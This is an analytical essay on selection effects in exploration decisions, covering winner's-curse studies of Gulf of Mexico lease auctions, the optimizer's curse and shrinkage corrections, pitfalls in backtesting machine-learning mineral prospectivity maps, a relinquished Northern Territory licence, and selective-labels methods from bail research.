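Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, calculated the winning bidders' profits on 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas that the government sold between 1954 and 1969. They valued each tract's production at the prices of the sale date, then subtracted drilling costs, royalties and the winning bid. On the 1,056 tracts in new areas, the winners made $1.28 billion in 1972 dollars, before taxes and the cost of surveys. This was 23% of what the oil and gas was worth after drilling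 costs, and the government got the rest. But the winners lost money, on average, on tracts with seven or more bidders, even though those tracts were valuable.

Mead, Sorensen and colleagues (1980), in *Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales*, calculated rates of return for 1,223 Gulf leases from the same years. As a group, the leases made money, but their returns were low. They earned 9.0% a year after tax, while US manufacturers earned 11.5%. Leases with a single bidder earned 11.1%, and those with five or more earned 7.8%. The comparison with manufacturing is rough because the manufacturers' figures come from company accounts.

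Low returns could also come from companies overvaluing tracts in general, without any selection effect. To separate the two, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated what each company would have made if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. Across all companies this came to $3.8 million per bid, compared with the $1.6 million per tract they actually made on the tracts they won. Part of the gap is unrelated to overestimation, because the most valuable tracts drew the most bids and so count more often in the first figure. But Texaco lost $8.5 million per tract won and would have lost $1.2 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on, so it was bidding too much in general.

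Most of the other bidders would also have made more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California's profit would have risen from $196 million to $358 million if it had cut every bid by 70% and its rivals had changed nothing. That gain somewhat overstates the benefit of bidding less, because the 70% cut is the best of about 40 possible adjustments, picked after the results were in.

The losses on tracts with seven or more bidders don't by themselves show that companies ignored the winner's curse. A company doesn't know how many rivals will bid, and a tract draws many bids partly because many surveys happened to look encouraging. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, therefore counted potential bidders, meaning large companies that had shown an interest in the surrounding area. Tracts with more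 than six potential bidders were about as profitable as the rest.

The winner's curse was still large. In the more competitive group, tracts that big companies won with a $1 million bid were worth roughly $5 million less, on average, than all the tracts on which they bid $1 million. In the less competitive group, the difference was about $2 million. Most of the big companies seem to have known this, since they typically bid about a third of what a tract was worth on average when they won it. They overestimated the value of the tracts they won but bid low enough to profit anyway. Texaco was again an exception.

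In auctions of tracts next to known deposits, companies that already held a neighboring tract knew more than the other bidders. These companies kept 42% of the value of the tracts they won, while outsiders kept 6% and roughly broke even. An outsider tends to win when the better-informed neighbor didn't think the tract was worth more.

### One company, many options

A company can suffer the same disappointment without any rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the company repeated it many times with fresh errors, the results would average out to the true value.

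The proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also sets out, takes three steps:

1. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, because it is the highest of them all.
2. The estimate for the truly best option averages out to that option's true value. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option.
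3. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one.

Together these give

average highest estimate ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the chosen option

The first inequality is strict whenever errors have some chance of ranking a worse option first. This can happen even when no one is optimistic or dishonest.

The chosen option disappoints more, on average, when the options are closer in true value. With three equally good options and estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the gaps between options widen, and an explorer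 choosing among many similar-looking targets should expect a lot of it.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose a system screens candidates whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system's errors follow the same curve and are independent of the true values. Each estimate is the true value plus the error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the expected top estimate in each case.

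| Candidates screened | Estimate for the top candidate | Its true value | Best true value available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The true value is, on average, half the estimate because true values and errors have the same distribution. If we know only that the two add up to 4.6, we have no reason to attribute more of the total to one than to the other, so each averages 2.3.

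A larger search is still worthwhile. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 doubles the true value of the top pick, but it also doubles the shortfall, from 1.1 to 2.3. A company that judged an AI system only by whether its picks met their estimates would conclude that the larger search was worse. The shortfall is smaller but still substantial when a company drills the top ten of 1,000 targets instead of only the first. Their estimates average about 3.7 and their true values about 1.9.

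High scores at the top of the list are also poor evidence that a system is good, because larger errors raise the top score. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 targets would have an expected estimate of 7.2 and an expected true value of only 1.4.

Very large searches also turn up a system's rare faults. If one candidate in 1,000 has a data error that adds 10 to its estimate, a search of ten candidates will include such an error about 1% of the time. A search of 1,000 will include at least one nearly two thirds of the time. A faulty candidate will then almost always rank first, and its true value will be about zero on average. Geologists who review the top-ranked targets before drilling may catch some of these errors, if they are visible to a person.

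These calculations treat the candidates as independent. A map divided into a million squares provides fewer than a million independent chances to be wrong, because neighboring squares share the same surveys and much of the same geology. An error that raises every estimate equally makes them all too high but doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

### Shrinking the estimate

The usual correction is to move each estimate part of the way back toward the average for candidates of its kind. Let m be the average true value, τ the standard deviation of the true values, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If V is the original estimate,

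corrected estimate = m + w × (V − m)

With w = 1 the company trusts the estimate completely, and with w = 0 it ignores it. Any w in between keeps a share w of the error and discards a share 1 − w of the candidate's real difference from the average. The mean squared mistake is therefore w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ², which is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all candidates with an estimate of V. The company chooses by looking at the estimates, and the corrected figure already takes the estimate into account, so selection doesn't bias it. Smith and Winkler call such adjustments "disciplined skepticism."

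In the example, w is one half, so the top estimate of 4.6 becomes 2.3. If a target has to be worth 3 to pay for its drilling, the correction changes the decision from drilling to not drilling. The ranking stays the same because every estimate shrinks by the same proportion.

That changes when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose 500 targets lie in well-surveyed ground, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 500 in poorly surveyed ground, where it is 2. The highest estimate will almost certainly come from the poorly surveyed half. On average, that estimate will be about 6.8 and the target will be worth about 1.4. The best-looking target in the well-surveyed half will have an average estimate of only 3.4 but be worth about 2.7. Shrinking the estimates usually puts the better target first, since w is 0.2 for the poor surveys and 0.8 for the good ones.

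To make this correction, a company has to know m, τ and σ. If it believes its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the real figure is 1, it will attribute too much of the spread in its estimates to real differences between candidates. It will then use w = 0.875 and correct the 4.6 to 4.0 rather than 2.3. More scores from the same system won't reveal the mistake. From the spread of 1,000 estimates, the company can tell that τ² + σ² is about 2, but not whether τ² and σ² are both 1 or are 1.75 and 0.25.

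A second, independent estimate of each candidate would help. If the two sets of estimates have unrelated errors, their covariance measures τ², the variance of the candidates' true values. But two AI models trained on the same surveys will probably share many errors, which would inflate the covariance. A company that took the models' agreement as confirmation would then shrink its estimates too little.

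The average m is hard to estimate in mineral exploration, where the top of the usual range for the greenfield success rate is 17 times the bottom. The value of m also matters most when the estimates are least reliable. If w is 0.2, four fifths of any error in m carries over into the corrected estimate.

A bell curve also fits deposit values poorly, because a few giant deposits hold much of the value, and a correction suited to ordinary deposits may shrink the estimate for a real giant too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in experiments at Meta. The method, as described in the paper's 2025 version, lets the assumed spread of true values vary between candidates, so the estimate of an unusually large effect doesn't have to shrink as much as the others. Mudd and colleagues report less bias than with existing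 methods, even when the model's assumptions are quite wrong. However, a company that runs many experiments can check its assumptions against past results far more easily than one that drills ten wells a year.

A company doesn't need a prior if it measures the chosen candidate again with data it didn't use to make the choice, because the new estimate will be unbiased. But if the company retests its top ten and then picks the best of the new results, the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale.

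### Why selection doesn't explain cautious chances of success

Selection alone could produce an error as large as Norway's, even if nobody inflated the estimates. Suppose the true sizes of prospects vary by a typical factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm), and the errors in estimating them vary just as much. If companies drill the quarter of prospects that look largest, the typical estimate for those prospects will be about 2.5 times the true size. These spreads are only illustrative, but they are plausible for oil prospects.

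The same reasoning predicts that the stated chances of success should be too high. Companies prefer prospects with a high estimated chance as well as a large estimated volume, so they should drill too many whose chance they overestimated. But wells in both Norway and Mexico succeeded far more often than forecast. Something else made the explorers cautious enough to outweigh the effect of selection. Their estimates for all prospects, including those they never drilled, were probably even further below the truth.

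Selection could bias the stated chances of success downward only if overestimates of size tended to go with underestimates of chance. Inconsistent definitions of success, which may explain part of the Norwegian record, could produce this pattern. An explorer who counts only large finds as successes will state a larger volume and a lower chance, so a company that chooses mainly by volume will favor that explorer's prospects. In this case the inconsistent definitions cause the error, and selection only makes it more common among the chosen prospects.

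Capen's account of Atlantic suggests another possible reason why geologists' stated chances of success were too low. Before the researchers had a working method, everyone at the company knew that its bids had to come down, and each department acted without knowing what the others were doing. The geologists lowered the chances of success, the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and Campbell took about 30% off as well. The bids were then so low that Atlantic bought nothing. If geologists at other companies made similar allowances and kept making them, their stated chances would be too low for decades. This is only one anecdote, though, and it doesn't explain why volume forecasts elsewhere stayed too high, since Atlantic's staff cut the sizes too.

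A company should probably correct its forecasts for selection only once, when it sets the bid or decides what to drill, and keep a record of the uncorrected forecasts. Otherwise, when the results come in, nobody will be able to tell how much of the error came from the geology and how much from the corrections.

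## Mineral maps tested on deposits already known

Oil companies can check a forecast soon after they drill the well. Mineral explorers rarely drill enough targets to judge a model this way, so they usually test it on known deposits. In such a backtest, the tester hides some deposits, trains the model on the rest, and checks whether it gives the hidden ones high scores. The choice of which deposits to hide can affect the result more than the choice of model.

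### From map layers to scores

A prospectivity map divides a region into cells and scores each one by how likely it is to hold a deposit. In *Integration of Geological Datasets for Gold Exploration in Nova Scotia*, Bonham-Carter, Agterberg and Wright (1988) assembled the data for an early digital version. They used one computer system to combine geological maps, airborne geophysical surveys, chemical analyses of lake sediment, records of known mineral occurrences, and lines such as fold axes and the contacts between rock formations.

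Mapmakers then look for values that are more common at known deposits than elsewhere. Suppose bands along the fold axes cover 20% of a region but contain 60% of its gold deposits, so deposits are three times as dense there as on average. Ground with high arsenic in the lake sediment covers 10% of the region and contains 50% of the deposits, so they are five times as dense there. If the two clues are independent, a cell with both is 15 times as likely as an average cell to hold gold. If the arsenic is high mainly because gold-bearing fluids followed the folds, the clues overlap and 15 is an overestimate.

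Machine-learning models fit a more flexible function that can account for such overlaps. They usually learn from cells with known deposits and cells without. Hardly anyone drills a cell just to confirm that it is barren, so mapmakers often pick the latter at random from the rest of the region.

### Measuring how well a map ranks deposits

To test a map, an evaluator ranks its cells by score and, working down from the top, plots the share of the area covered so far against the share of known deposits found in it. The plot is called a success-rate curve if the model was trained on those deposits, and it then shows only how well the model fits its training data. If the deposits were held back from training, the plot is called a prediction-rate curve.

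A map can identify the sites used to build it much better than it identifies others. Landslide researchers build and test hazard maps in the same way as mineral maps. North of Lisbon, a model was trained on 43 older landslides, and the tenth of the area it rated most hazardous contained 61% of them but only 41% of the 49 landslides that happened later. In a Manitoba district with 15 known sulfide deposits, models recognized a high share of the deposits they had trained on, but very few of the seven that the testers held back.

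A prediction-area plot shows similar information by score. One line gives the share of deposits that lie above each score, and the other gives the share of the area above that score, on an axis that runs downward. The lines cross where the two shares add up to 100%, for example where 20% of the area contains 80% of the deposits. With random scores, the lines would cross at 50%, and with a better map they cross higher. Mapmakers can draw the plot with training deposits or held-out ones, but it tests prediction only when the deposits were held out.

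Many testers reduce the ranking to one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen cell with a deposit scores higher than a randomly chosen cell without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC measures discrimination but not calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

### An eightfold gain

Suppose a region has a million cells and one deposit per 10,000 cells. Suppose also that the highest-ranked 10% of cells on a map contain 80% of the held-out deposits, eight times what chance would give.

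| Cells | Number | Deposits | Share with a deposit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 100,000 | 80 | 0.08% |
| Not flagged | 900,000 | 20 | 0.002% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

This is a good map, with an AUC of about 0.85 even if it doesn't rank the cells within each group. It could save a company a lot of money by helping it decide where to fly the next survey. But 1,249 of every 1,250 flagged cells have no deposit, so the company can't use it to decide where to drill. If deposits were ten times rarer, the AUC would be the same, but the share of flagged cells with a deposit would drop from 0.08% to 0.008%.

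Confirming the gain by drilling is impractical. Distinguishing a hit rate of 0.08% from one of 0.01% would take about 14,000 holes in flagged cells and as many in cells chosen at random, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Explorers therefore have good reason to use backtests at this stage.

Maps with similar AUCs can differ widely in how much land they mark as promising. Karakas, Civci and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Comparison of Some Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Metallic Mineral Deposits*, used two common methods to map the probability of iron across 2,340 square kilometers of Türkiye. The AUCs were 0.85 and 0.89, but one method gave a probability of at least 90% to 207 square kilometers and the other to 404. The backtest had only 15 iron occurrences and 24 comparison points, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is too large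 to show which map to follow.

The 90% isn't the chance of finding iron either. Iron made up 15 of the 39 training points, or odds of 15 to 24, and it is far rarer in the ground. If one cell in 10,000 has iron, the stated odds of 9 to 1 need this correction:

corrected odds = 9 × (0.0001 / 0.625) ≈ 0.0014

Correction lowers the 90% to about 0.14%. This correction is rough because Karakas and colleagues favored comparison points near known iron, which don't represent the whole area. Still, a company that multiplied the 90% by the value of a mine would get a figure that is far too high.

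### How location leaks into the score

The processes that form ore often produce several deposits close together. If a tester withholds deposits from the training data at random, most of them will have a neighbor that remains in it. A model can then score well by learning where the known deposits are, without learning any geology.

Tests on gold deposits in Finland's Central Lapland greenstone belt show how large this effect can be. The belt has 27 recorded occurrences of one type of gold deposit. A simple model that averages over the most similar training points got an AUC of 0.81 from map coordinates alone, which amounts to drawing contours around the known gold. The testers then repeated the test after removing all training points within a set distance of each test point.

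| What the model received | AUC, nearby training points kept | AUC, none within 30 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates only | 0.81 | about 0.5 |
| Geological, geophysical and geochemical layers | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Close to known gold, the layers added only 0.05 to what the contours gave. At 30 kilometers they added more than 0.3, so they contain information that applies to new areas. A tester who looked only at the 0.86 could not have told these two situations apart.

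More flexible models can memorize locations even better. When each Lapland deposit covered a block of cells instead of one, random splits put parts of the same deposit in both training and test data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then scored a perfect 1.00. When nearby training points were removed, it did worse than simple linear models, which scored about 0.85.

Location can leak even if the model never receives coordinates. For *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026), Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues trained neural networks to identify six rock types from the chemistry of 9,473 South Australian drill samples. A standard network averaged 62% accuracy across the rock types when they split the samples at random, but 40% when they held out whole blocks of ground. Guessing would give 17%, so about half of the network's advantage over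 guessing in the random split came from having seen nearby samples.

The ranking of the networks also reversed between the random split and the held-out blocks. On the random split, the standard network scored 62% and a Bayesian network, which represents its own parameters as uncertain, scored 60%. The Bayesian network led by 43% to 40% on the held-out blocks. These gaps are small enough to be noise, but a company choosing a model by the random split would have had no reason to suspect that the order might reverse.

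Looking near known deposits is sensible because exploration succeeds much more often there (brownfield) than elsewhere (greenfield), but it doesn't require AI. A contour map of known deposits costs almost nothing to make, so it is a better baseline for a prospectivity map than random guessing.

### A map of the whole United States

In *Masked Mineral Modeling*, Nair, Coleman and colleagues (2025) trained a network to fill in missing parts of a mineral map. They divided the 48 adjoining US states into one-mile squares and recorded which of ten metals people had reported in each. They then hid either a rectangle or all records of some metals in windows 50 miles on a side, and the network had to restore them.

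On test windows from random places, the best model found 22% of the hidden records. Its Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual records on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. These figures imply that very roughly half of the squares it flagged had a record.

That is less impressive than it would be in unexplored country, because the model already had information about these windows. The largest training set had 100,000 windows of 2,500 square miles each, or about 80 times the area of the country. Unless Nair and colleagues removed the overlaps, which they don't mention doing, nearly every test square had also appeared in training. When they hid only some metals, the model's input still included the other metals at the same spot, and predicting that a recorded lead mine also has silver is much easier than finding a mine.

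They also ran a stricter test, holding out a 300-mile square around the McDermitt Caldera, a large lithium deposit on the border of Nevada and Oregon. Lithium wasn't one of the ten metals, so the test didn't show whether the model would have found McDermitt. On random windows, their model clearly beat a vision transformer, another type of neural network. In the held-out square, the transformer matched their model but needed five times as much training.

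Finally, Nair and colleagues ran the model over 819,050 square miles with no records of any of the ten metals. It flagged 0.46% of this land, which they take as a sign that the model is conservative. But a low rate is only good if the flagged squares are the right ones. Three of the four mainland clusters it flagged, for iron or zinc, matched existing mines for materials such as sand, stone and clay. This doesn't show that the clusters contain iron or zinc, and finding out would require sampling or drilling.

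### Choosing which deposits to hide

Specialists call any test on hidden deposits a blind test. The main versions answer different questions.

| Deposits hidden | What the test estimates | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | Whether the others predict it; useful with very few deposits | Its neighbors stay in the training data |
| A random half | Performance among known deposits | Location leaks |
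| All those in one block | Performance in new ground | The geology of the block may differ |
| All those found after a given date | Performance on the next discoveries | The layers may include later knowledge |

Hiding one deposit at a time can be informative even when only a handful are known. The Lac de Gras diamond field in northern Canada had six known ore bodies and another 15 pipes of the same volcanic rock that contained only microscopic diamonds. Testers hid each ore body in turn and predicted it from the other five, then tried to predict all six from the 15 poor pipes, which gave bad predictions. Many maps are trained on every recorded occurrence, however small, and this result suggests that such maps may be good at finding ground that isn't worth mining.

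This kind of test can also make a model look worse than it is. Removing a deposit leaves slightly fewer deposits in the training data, so the model's scores drop a little when it scores that deposit. Removing a barren cell has the opposite effect. In Lapland, with the 30-kilometer gap, this artifact cut the AUC from 0.84 to 0.70. Hiding one deposit and one barren cell together, then comparing their scores from the same model, corrects the problem.

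Holding out blocks is the best protection against location leakage, but the right size depends on how the company will use the map. If it plans to drill within a few kilometers of a mine, a 30-kilometer gap excludes information it will have, but a one-kilometer gap is far too small if it is exploring a new district.

Splitting by discovery date comes closest to a real forecast. It also reveals the effect of changes over time, such as a shift from deposits exposed at the surface to buried ones. For the landslides near Lisbon, the highest-ranked tenth of the area contained 41% of later slides when the testers split the data by date, and 37% when they trained on one half of the area and predicted the other. Splitting by both date and area gave even lower figures.

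Training a model on deposits found before a cutoff date and testing it on later ones works only if the map data also predates the cutoff. After a discovery, geologists remap the surrounding rocks and take many more samples, so a modern map can reveal where the test deposits are. Language models have a similar problem if their training data describes the discovery.

None of these splits hides the deposits from the people who build the model. A geologist who knows where all the gold is may choose layers that happen to match it. Teams also try many models and settings and tend to report the best score, which is likely to be too high because it was selected partly for luck (the optimizer's curse). With only ten or twenty deposits held out, scores can vary a lot by chance.

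### Ground that nobody has tested

Most cells that mapmakers label barren are simply unexplored. If they pick these cells at random, few will contain a deposit and the mistakes hardly affect the AUC. The greater problem is that the known deposits are a biased sample, because people found them where they looked. The relationship is

chance of a recorded deposit = chance of a deposit × chance that someone has found it

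Methods that learn from positive and unlabeled cases treat cells with no recorded deposit as a mixture of barren ground and undiscovered deposits. The model learns to predict the probability that a cell has a recorded deposit. If explorers have found the same share of deposits everywhere, say a fifth, multiplying that probability by five gives the probability that the cell has any deposit, without changing how the cells rank.

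Explorers have found a larger share of the deposits in some kinds of ground than in others. Suppose exposed rock has two deposits per 1,000 cells and explorers have found half of them, while ground under thick sediment has ten per 1,000 and they have found a twentieth. The records then contain 1 deposit per 1,000 cells in exposed rock and 0.5 under sediment. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank the exposed rock higher, although the covered ground has five times as many deposits per cell. A backtest will give this model an excellent score, because the deposits held back for testing come from the same records.

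*GeoCFM* (Eliasof and Haber, 2026) avoids labeling any cell barren. Its model starts with randomly scattered points and uses eight layers of mostly geophysical data to learn to move them toward places where gold and copper occur. Repeated runs give many possible patterns of deposits, and the density of points serves as the map. Eliasof and Haber tested the model on US Geological Survey data. They divided the area into large tiles, held out a fifth of them, and discarded any training patch that touched a held-out tile.

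The new method's top-ranked 5% of cells in the test patches contained 25% of the known occurrences, five times what chance would give. The best competing method, a network trained with made-up barren cells, reached 13%. This is good evidence that the new method ranks unfamiliar ground better. The method is still coarse, since the points it generated were typically about a dozen kilometers from the known deposits.

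The bias in the records remains even when a model does without barren cells. Eliasof and Haber's model learns where people have recorded deposits, so it would score the exposed rock in the example above higher for the same reason as any other model.

Testers can also make the comparison harder by choosing barren cells that resemble deposits. *Korzhinskii-Net* (Kriuk, 2026) took its barren cells from a ring around each known deposit, leaving out the closest ground and distant ground that any model could rule out. It scored models on precision, the share of flagged cells that hold deposits, averaged over different cutoffs. The strongest conventional method scored only 0.235 on this test. When Kriuk drew the barren cells at random instead, every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.30, so the choice of barren cells could affect the score more than the choice among conventional methods.

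The harder test may penalize a model for correct predictions. Explorers are most likely to find another deposit near a known one, so some of the "barren" cells in the ring may contain ore.

Kriuk's own model scored 0.708 across six Russian ore provinces. It is a neural network that has to obey simplified equations for how fluid and heat move through rock and where metal comes out of solution. Removing those equations cut the score to 0.171, so they seem to matter. The comparison with other methods is much weaker evidence:

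- Kriuk split the deposits at random within each province, so training deposits could lie close to hidden ones.
- The new model used surface data such as faults and earthquakes, but Kriuk switched these off for the conventional methods, which then ranked deposits about as well as chance or worse. In Lapland, linear models with a normal set of layers did far better than chance. Without the surface data the new model still scored 0.547, so this advantage explains only part of the gap.
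- Two of the provinces had only eight and nine deposits, and in a third the model scored a perfect 1.000, which is itself a reason to look for leakage.

Kriuk also reports that the top 5% of the ranked cells contain at least 95% of the deposits. This can't be true in the province of Berezovskoye, where 32% of the test cells contain deposits, because even a perfect ranking could fit only about a sixth of those cells into the top 5%. Such a high share of deposits also makes precision look far better than it would be in the field. If a tenth of the cells held deposits, roughly half of the cells flagged by a map as good as the one with the eightfold gain would contain deposits, instead of 0.08%.

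### Smoothed layers

The map layers can also make a model look better than it is. Geophysical aircraft take measurements along flight lines, so mapmakers estimate the values in between, often with a single smooth surface. In a rare-earth example from Caers, the lines were 100 meters apart, and the smooth surface had only about half the variance of the real measurements. The drill samples in that example were 15 centimeters long, and mapmakers often average drill results over larger volumes to match the geophysics. According to Caers, this creates correlations that aren't real and leads to many false positives.

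Suppose, for example, that a magnetic reading and a metal grade both follow the same regional trend, and each also varies locally for unrelated reasons. If the trend and the local variation have equal variance, the correlation between the reading and the grade is 0.5. Averaging both measurements enough to remove the local variation halves the variance of each and raises their correlation to 1. That correlation is correct for the averages, but a drill hole a few inches wide samples the local grade, and the smoothed reading explains only half of the variance in local grade.

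Caers recommends stochastic simulation, which generates many versions of the layer. Each version matches the measurements exactly and varies between the measured points as much as real ground does. If a target scores highly in only a few versions, its high score on the smooth map depended a lot on how the mapmaker filled the gaps.

### Tests in simulated ground

In a simulated region, the tester knows what is in every cell, including those the model never sampled. Jeevankumar and colleagues used this to test whether a model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are unreliable, which real data can't show directly. Explorers care about this because some systems place the next drill hole where the model is most uncertain and new data should therefore improve it most.

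They generated regions with known probabilities of ore and placed simulated drill holes in clusters, as real companies do. To get a reference answer, which they call an oracle, they redrew the drilling results 80 times, retrained the model each time, and recorded how much its prediction for each place changed. They then trained a small group of models on a single set of results, which is all a company would have, and checked whether ranking places by how much these models disagreed gave the same order as the oracle.

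With five models, the usual measure of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the oracle, where 1 is perfect agreement. A measure based on the gap between the highest and lowest predictions did slightly better, at 0.48. With 40 models, the usual measure did better, at 0.72 compared with 0.68. So a company that trains only a few models gets a fairly poor guide to where it would learn most by drilling. Another published measure had a correlation of about zero when the choice was simply ore or no ore, so it would give the company no guidance in that case.

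Disagreement between models also doesn't reveal errors they all share. Jeevankumar and colleagues give the example of barren granite next to a drilled ore body. If no hole has sampled the granite, every model may wrongly predict, with high confidence, that the ore extends into it. In the simulations, such errors were concentrated at the edges of densely drilled ground, where a company is likely to look next.

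These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles real geology, and Jeevankumar and colleagues chose a simple simulation over a realistic one. When they repeated the comparison on South Australian drill samples, the gap measure again did better with five models or fewer, but by a smaller margin. Deposits can also be much easier to find in simulations than in real ground. The top 5% of cells in Eliasof and Haber's simulated maps contained 72% of the deposits, compared with 25% in their real maps.

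### What new drilling can add

A backtest with large held-out blocks can do two things that drilling a few holes can't. It can show that a model ranks known types of deposit better than a contour map does at a given distance from the training data. It can also eliminate bad models cheaply, since a model that can't find known deposits is unlikely to find new ones of the same kind.

But a backtest reveals very little about the targets at the very top of the list, which are the ones a company drills. In the region with a million cells and 100 deposits, suppose one of the ten highest-scoring cells holds a deposit. That would be a thousand times the base rate and an excellent result for an explorer. But if the backtest hid 27 of the 100 deposits, that one would not be among them about three times in four, so the test would usually give no sign of how good the top of the list was.

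Only new drilling or sampling can measure the hit rate in unexplored cells or show whether they are barren. Caers describes a small step in this direction in the Cape Smith area of Canada, where a model updated its map during geological fieldwork. Several places it marked on the ninth day later turned out to have nickel, copper and cobalt. Caers doesn't report how many marked places had none, so these finds don't give a hit rate.

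To learn as much as possible from a few holes, a company should fix the ranking of targets before it drills and report the result of every hole. It should also drill some targets where the model and the contour map disagree, such as high-scoring ground far from any known deposit, because both maps would have predicted a hit beside an existing mine.

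## Ground abandoned on a model's advice: errors nobody observes

Companies also use models to decide where not to explore, and hardly anyone goes back to check those decisions. In March 2023 Earth AI, which explores with its own machine-learning model, decided that 93 blocks (about 296 square kilometers) of a licence in Australia's Northern Territory were a low priority and gave them up. Waian, Baker and Teslyuk (2023) told the territory's government in *EL31951 Elkedra Project Partial Relinquish Report 2023* that the results suggested a low probability of mineralization there. If those blocks contain ore, Earth AI's own exploration will never find it.

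### What 35 readings can rule out

Earth AI's geologists checked the blocks with a handheld X-ray fluorescence analyzer, which measures the elements at the surface of a sample. Waian and colleagues report that they took 35 readings, 33 on rock chips and two on soil, and sent five rock samples to a laboratory. The geologists did no drilling or geophysical surveys. *EL 31952 Elkedra Project Partial Relinquish Report 2023* (2023) reports that the company gave up blocks on the neighboring licence without any field work.

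Waian and colleagues say that the 35 readings "further validated" the model's result. They don't give the values, but even 35 low readings would be weak support. A low reading shows that one piece of rock or soil contains little of the metals the device can detect, and there was only one reading for every 8.5 square kilometers. If a deposit had left traces of metal across one square kilometer of the surface, 35 readings at random places would have had an 11% chance of hitting them. A company that gave such a deposit a 5% chance beforehand should lower that to about 4.5% after 35 low readings.

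Earth AI's geologists followed the best exposed rock and collected anything that looked altered, rather than sampling at random, so they probably did better than 11% where rock is exposed. But sand, gravel and flood deposits cover 40% to 50% of the project area, and a handheld device can't measure the rock under them or rule out ore deep beneath exposed rock.

The company had another reason to give up ground. A Northern Territory Government fact sheet says that a licence holder must reduce its area every two operational years. The usual cut is 50%, though the Department of Industry, Tourism and Trade's *Reduction of title area for an Exploration Licence* explains that a holder may always keep four blocks. The company may therefore have given up a block only because it looked worse than the ones it kept, not because it seemed barren. The report concludes only that the ground is "low priority".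 That claim is much easier to defend, but testing it would still require drilling both kinds of block.

### Three hits and an unknown number of misses

The 93 blocks are a case of selective labels, because Earth AI didn't drill them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes each recorded outcome as the actual outcome multiplied by 1 if someone observed it and by 0 if not. An untested deposit therefore looks the same as barren ground unless the record also shows where people tested.

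Suppose a model ranks 100 targets. The company drills the top ten and three succeed, a hit rate of 30%. How good the model is depends on how many of the other 90 would have succeeded if drilled.

| Deposits among the 90 undrilled targets | Success rate if someone drilled them | Share of all deposits the company found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 18 | 20% | 14% |
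| 27 | 30% | 10% |

The company sees the same three hits in every row. The model is excellent in the first row, but in the last, the company could have expected as many hits from ten targets picked at random.

Finding a low share of the deposits doesn't always mean the model is bad. With 18 deposits left behind, there were 21 in all, and even a perfect ranking could have found only ten of them with ten holes. A company that can afford only ten holes mainly wants to know whether a different ten would have found more. But a company about to give ground up needs to know what is in the ground it rejected, which the hit rate doesn't measure. Earth AI's published success rate counts targets it drilled, so it leaves out the 93 blocks.

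The same gap can occur inside a drill hole. At the Kogodai copper prospect in the Altai, geologists mostly assayed core in which they could see sulfide minerals, plus a few samples on either side. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) reports that in the median hole they assayed only 36% of the length. The rest probably contains less copper on average, because geologists looked at it and saw no sulfides. If a model ignores the unassayed core, it will learn only from core that people picked for its copper, but if it treats that core as barren, it will learn that there is no copper wherever geologists saw none.

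### Judges who release more defendants

The best-known work on this problem concerns bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only defendants who go home can miss their court date. An algorithm that would release different people is therefore hard to evaluate, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

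Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied it to New York City, using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, of whom judges released 73.6%. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would miss a court date. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

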